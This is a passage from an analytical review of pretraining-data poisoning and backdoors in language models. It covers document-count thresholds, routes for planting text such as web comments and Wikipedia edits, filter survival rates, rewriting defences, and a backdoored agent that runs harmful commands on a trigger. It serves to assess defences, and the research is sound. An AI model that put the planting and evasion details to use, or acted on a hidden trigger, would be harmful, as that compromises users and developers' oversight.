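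Souly and colleagues also trained only dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many of the largest models are instead mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, or experts. Such a model might have a trillion parameters but use 40 billion for any one token, and it isn't clear which number should count as N. The routing might matter too. If the trigger always leads to the same experts, they can learn the backdoor from every poisoned document, but if the route changes during training, each expert learns from only some of them.

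Developers also increasingly end pretraining with a phase, often called mid-training, that uses selected, high-quality data. Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows what happens to poison in this phase. If the selection removes all the poison, mid-training is clean training after the attack, and such training weakened the backdoor in Pythia-6.9B. If some poisoned documents remain, they could have more influence than earlier in pretraining, because they make up a larger share of the data and little training follows them.

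Deduplication, the removal of repeated documents, would stop an attacker who planted the same text many times. Quality filters remove poisoned documents along with other unwanted text. Both change how many documents the attacker has to plant, but not how many the model has to train on for the backdoor to work. Larger batches could change that second number, though it is unclear from current evidence whether they would raise or lower it.

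### More text, more openings

Suppose that a developer builds a corpus by sampling evenly from the web, and that an attacker wrote a share s of the available text. The corpus then contains about

s · D / L

poisoned documents, where L is their average length in tokens. Take an attacker who controls one token in ten million and writes documents of 1,680 tokens. A corpus of 12 billion tokens would contain about one of them, a corpus of 260 billion about 15, and a corpus of 15 trillion about 890 (own arithmetic). The attacker has done the same amount of work in all three cases, but only the largest corpus contains enough poison for a gibberish backdoor, even if a Chinchilla-optimal model of that size needs 840 documents.

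If the threshold grows as D^g, the share of the web that the attacker must control changes as D^(g−1), which falls as D grows whenever g is less than 1. So the claim that attacks become easier with scale requires only that the threshold grow more slowly than the corpus, not that it stay constant.

This argument assumes that opportunities for planting text expand in proportion to the dataset, which Souly and colleagues state but didn't measure. A developer can get more tokens by repeating the same text, licensing books, or generating text with another model. Licensed books give an outside attacker few new chances to plant text. Repeating text shows the model the same poisoned documents again, and nobody has established whether a repeated document has as much effect as a new one.

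The best-known evidence that outsiders can alter training data is now dated. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined ten image datasets made up of lists of web addresses. Because the content at an address can change after the list is compiled, an outsider who took over lapsed addresses could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset. They also studied Wikipedia, which developers usually download as a periodic snapshot, and estimated that an English snapshot could have included harmful edits to 6.5% of its articles before editors reversed them. The median for the other languages they studied was 8.2%.

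These are estimates of what an attacker could have done, since Carlini and colleagues altered nothing. They expected that limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below 6.5%. They searched two of the image datasets for signs that anyone had already exploited the weakness and found none. After hearing about the weakness, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets began publishing cryptographic fingerprints of the content, which let users detect later changes. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed taking the snapshot in random order or delaying it long enough for editors to reverse bad edits.

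At the time, they compared their percentages with the poisoning rates that earlier attacks had needed. If the number of documents is what matters, an attacker would need far less than 6.5% of English Wikipedia. It has millions of articles, so even a thousandth of that share would be several hundred articles.

Souly and colleagues convert the same 6.5% into about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset. This would require Wikipedia to make up about 4% of Dolma (own arithmetic), but *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* puts Wikipedia's share at 0.067% of the documents in a later version. The sixtyfold gap is probably too large to be explained by the first share being of tokens and the second of documents.

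Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages where developers get much of their pretraining text, is harder to protect. There is no trusted original to compare a page with and no editor to reverse a bad change, and a legitimate page can change by any amount between two visits. Carlini and colleagues offered no general solution for it.

### How much planted text reaches a training corpus

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates how much of the text that strangers add to other people's web pages, such as reader comments, would end up in a training corpus. The estimate, about 0.13%, is the product of three proportions. In a sample of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, 3.4% had comments. When the researchers replaced comments with their own text in stored copies of such pages, 72% of the replacements survived conversion to plain text. Of the pages where the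 text survived, 5.5% passed the filters used for Dolma 3, a recent open dataset.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages to get 250 documents into the corpus, and about 650,000 to get 840 in (own arithmetic). The paper describes the first as feasible for an automated campaign.

The filters hardly distinguished planted comments from genuine ones. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted text. This makes sense because the filters score whole pages, and a comment is a small part of a page. Removing duplicate documents made no difference, presumably because the planted text sat on different pages. Repeatedly rewording the text based on the filters' results didn't significantly raise its pass rate either, which also suggests that the rest of the page determines whether it passes.

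Not every way of getting poisoned text into training data works. Advertisers can place material on a huge number of pages, but the same paper examined more than a million advertising slots on pages in Common Crawl and found no advertisement whose text had reached the archive. The archive stores each page before the advertisements load.

The 0.13% estimate probably can't be combined directly with the threshold of 250. It counts every page with comments as open to the attacker, but in the paper's own breakdown, fewer than a quarter of such pages accept comments without an account. (That breakdown lists 372,883 pages with comments, about twice the number of pages in the main sample, so the two counts can't describe the same data.) The researchers also never posted anything on a live site, where moderation and spam protection would remove some posts.

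The bigger problem is that the planted comments were short. They averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, while the gibberish documents averaged 1,680 tokens. So 250 comments would contain only about 3% as many poisoned tokens as the 250 documents that planted the backdoor. If the number of poisoned tokens matters more than the number of documents, an attacker would need about 8,400 comments, and more than 6 million attempts (own arithmetic). Each comment would also share its document with ordinary text, and none of the gibberish runs tested that exact arrangement.

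Hostile text does reach Common Crawl. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports an audit that found material there from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of pieces of propaganda. DFRLab considers it almost certain that the network aims to influence language models' answers. This is evidence that a determined organisation can get a great deal of text into the archive, but it isn't evidence of a backdoor, because propaganda is meant to affect everyone's answers, not only answers to prompts that contain a trigger.

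### What a constant count demands of a filter

A filter that catches half the poisoned documents forces the attacker to plant twice as many. That would mean another nine million documents if the attack needed 0.1% of a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, but it means only 250 more if the attack needs 250. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters must catch almost every poisoned document.

How nearly perfect depends on the size of the attack. Suppose that m poisoned documents would reach the corpus without a filter and that K documents are too few to plant the backdoor. The filter then has to catch a share of at least

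1 − K/m.

With K = 100, as in the gibberish runs, a filter must catch 90% of 1,000 poisoned documents, 99% of 10,000 or 99.9% of 100,000 to leave only 100 (own arithmetic). A filter that catches a fixed share of poisoned documents therefore protects the model only up to a certain number of them, and collecting more training data doesn't raise that number.

A filter for pretraining data can wrongly flag many clean documents without doing much harm. If documents average 1,000 tokens, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens has 15 billion of them, and a filter that wrongly flags one in a thousand flags 15 million. That is too many to read in search of 250 poisoned ones, but the developer can discard them all unread and lose only 0.1% of the corpus. The filter can therefore flag documents far more readily than one whose false alarms interrupt users.

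Recognising the poison is harder. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* tested one promising method, in which a language model rewrites each paragraph in clean, encyclopedic prose before training. Some developers already do this to improve the quality of web text. The researchers planted four kinds of poison in pages that had passed all the other filters, then checked what remained after rewriting.

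| Planted text | Share of documents in which it survived |
|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 1.2% |
| Repetition of earlier text after a trigger | 1.0% |
| Trigger attached to a harmful exchange | 6.7% (the harmful content survived in 70.0%) |
| A plain claim that one thing is better than another | 65.3% |

Rewriting would largely defeat the gibberish backdoor. If a developer trained only on rewritten text, an attacker would need to get about 21,000 documents through the earlier filters for 250 to remain after rewriting (own arithmetic). Rewriting also removed most triggers from the harmful exchanges, and a backdoor can't form without its trigger. But this protection depends on the trigger looking out of place, and a developer who mixes the original pages with the rewritten ones would still train on the poison. The test also covered only about 260 to 310 documents of each kind and a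 single rewriting model.

Hu and colleagues give a reason not to rely on filters that look for strange strings, since such filters would have nothing obvious to find in their attack. Their more effective poisoned documents were ordinary prose without conversation markers, and their more effective trigger was text that can occur naturally in a user's request. They did not run these documents through a filtering or rewriting pipeline, so how many would survive is unknown.

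Developers can't assume that poison inconspicuous enough to pass filters will have no lasting effect. The command backdoor lasted better when it was planted in ordinary prose than in imitation conversations. In the propaganda study, the reverse was true. Claims without conversation markers shifted the preferences of a base model with 1.3 billion parameters by 18.2 percentage points, about as much as claims laid out as a conversation. After fine-tuning, the effect of the unmarked claims had vanished, while the conversational claims still had an effect of 2.6 points.

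Searching the corpus for the payload is also not enough, because Bouaziz and colleagues taught their models secret responses that never appeared in the training data.

Other measures concern where text comes from. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* suggests removing comments or filtering them separately, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to find new additions. These measures would help against text added to other people's pages, but not against attackers who have their own websites. The paper also warns that attacks may be easier in languages with little text online and against developers who publish their filters. However, outside researchers can study filters properly only when developers publish them.

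### Testing a defence at the wrong dose

A defence that works against a fixed poisoning rate may fail against a fixed number of poisoned documents, and vice versa. Suppose researchers test a filter that removes 99% of poisoned documents on a corpus of 12 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. The corpus would contain about 7,100 poisoned documents of the usual length. The filter would leave 71, too few for a gibberish backdoor, so the defence would appear to work. At the same poisoning rate in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, it would leave about 89,000 and appear to fail (own arithmetic). Neither test shows how the filter would perform against an attacker who plants 2,000 documents in the larger corpus. It would leave only 20 of them, too few for the attack to succeed.

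Testing a defence at a fixed poisoning rate can also make it look more effective than it is. A method that looks for groups of similar documents, or for strings that occur suspiciously often, can find 8.9 million poisoned documents much more easily than 250. Even 0.001%, the lowest rate at which the gibberish attack of Zhang and colleagues still worked, would amount to about 89,000 documents in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens (own arithmetic). A more informative test would keep the number of poisoned documents near the minimum the attack needs and enlarge the corpus.

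Adding clean data is the clearest example of a defence that wrongly relies on lowering the poisoning rate. Doubling the corpus halves that rate, but in the gibberish runs it didn't stop 250 poisoned documents from creating the backdoor.

### Looking for the backdoor in a finished model

A developer can't be certain of catching all the poisoned data, so it would help to find backdoors after training. Souly and colleagues group the methods for defending a model into five types. Some look for odd strings in a user's input, but the many oddities in real inputs cause false alarms. Some try to reconstruct the trigger from the model, for example by finding suspicious neurons. Some alter the input slightly to try to break the trigger, which fails if the trigger depends on meaning rather than exact wording. Others retrain the model on harmless examples or remove parts of it, though retraining can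 be ineffective for large models. The last type trains a classifier to tell backdoored models from clean ones.

The classifier would be especially hard to train for the largest models, because it needs examples of both clean and backdoored models, and nobody is going to pretrain dozens of frontier models with backdoors. Researchers would have to train it on small models or on models backdoored by fine-tuning, and then hope that it works on a much larger model poisoned in pretraining.

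Ordinary testing is unlikely to find the trigger by chance. A sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 is one of 10^15 possibilities (own arithmetic), and a trigger needn't be a fixed string. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that it could be a combination of topics, a particular tool or permission, or something that builds up over several turns of a conversation. Testing a model in a chat window therefore can't show how it will behave as an agent with other tools and instructions. Standard capability tests don't help either, because the poisoned agents trained by Hu and colleagues scored about as well on clean tasks as the unpoisoned ones.

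Hu and colleagues consider controlling an agent's actions the more practical defence. Whatever the trigger is, the agent must eventually try to run a command, and another system can inspect that command first. The developer can also confine the agent to an isolated environment, give it only the permissions it needs, or require a person to approve risky operations. Matsuoka likewise recommends controls outside the model, partly because an unpoisoned agent can acquire similar hidden instructions later, through its stored memory or added software. These defences don't depend on how many documents the attacker planted, but they do little against a payload that is only text, such as a false answer.

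By 5 August 2026, Matsuoka had found no public record of a real attack in which a dormant backdoor or hidden instruction was activated and caused widespread damage. This is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence of how many models contain a backdoor, because a backdoor whose trigger nobody has used would leave no record.

### From the corpus to the deployed model

The extrapolation's weakest assumption is that the backdoor will still work when the model reaches users. A backdoor that produces gibberish can survive clean post-training, but an agent poisoned with 2,500 harmful-command documents produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts after such training, even with 32 tries per prompt. We therefore can't treat the bound of 840 documents as the number needed to compromise a deployed agent.

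Hu and colleagues expect models of production size to be at least as vulnerable as their own, because success rose with size and showed no sign of levelling off. The second reason is doubtful because, with the stronger trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agents already succeeded on 92.7% of prompts within 32 tries, which leaves little room for a further rise. The success rate per try, at about half, has more room to rise. The largest of their three model sizes is also less than seven times the smallest, and a trillion-parameter model is 250 times larger than that largest size. They acknowledge that only much more expensive pretraining could confirm their expectation, and they call how persistence scales the most consequential open question.

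Multiplying the most favourable numbers from the gibberish, command and propaganda studies would be a mistake, because they come from different kinds of document. One kind passed the filters, another planted a backdoor with 250 documents, and a third planted a backdoor that survived post-training.

### Models "of any size"

In its October 2025 account of the gibberish experiment, Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours and says it is unclear how far the trend will hold as models grow. The headline, however, claims that a small number of samples can poison language models of any size. Read literally, that covers models with fifty times as many parameters as any in the experiment, and payloads that nobody had tested.

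Souly and colleagues conclude in their abstract that attacks on large models "may be easier" than people had believed. In the discussion, they state without qualification that attacks become easier with scale. But they also write that they explored a narrow subset of backdoors, that more complex behaviours might need more data, and that they did not demonstrate a successful attack from start to finish.

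Later papers tend to repeat the finding without these limits. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* states that 250 documents are enough "regardless of model or dataset size", and uses that number to calculate how many web pages an attacker would have to reach. Hu and colleagues are more precise, saying that the number of documents needed is nearly constant only for simpler payloads. But they also cite Souly and colleagues for showing that poisoned behaviour survives fine-tuning and preference training, although Souly and colleagues did not assess whether it survives realistic post-training.
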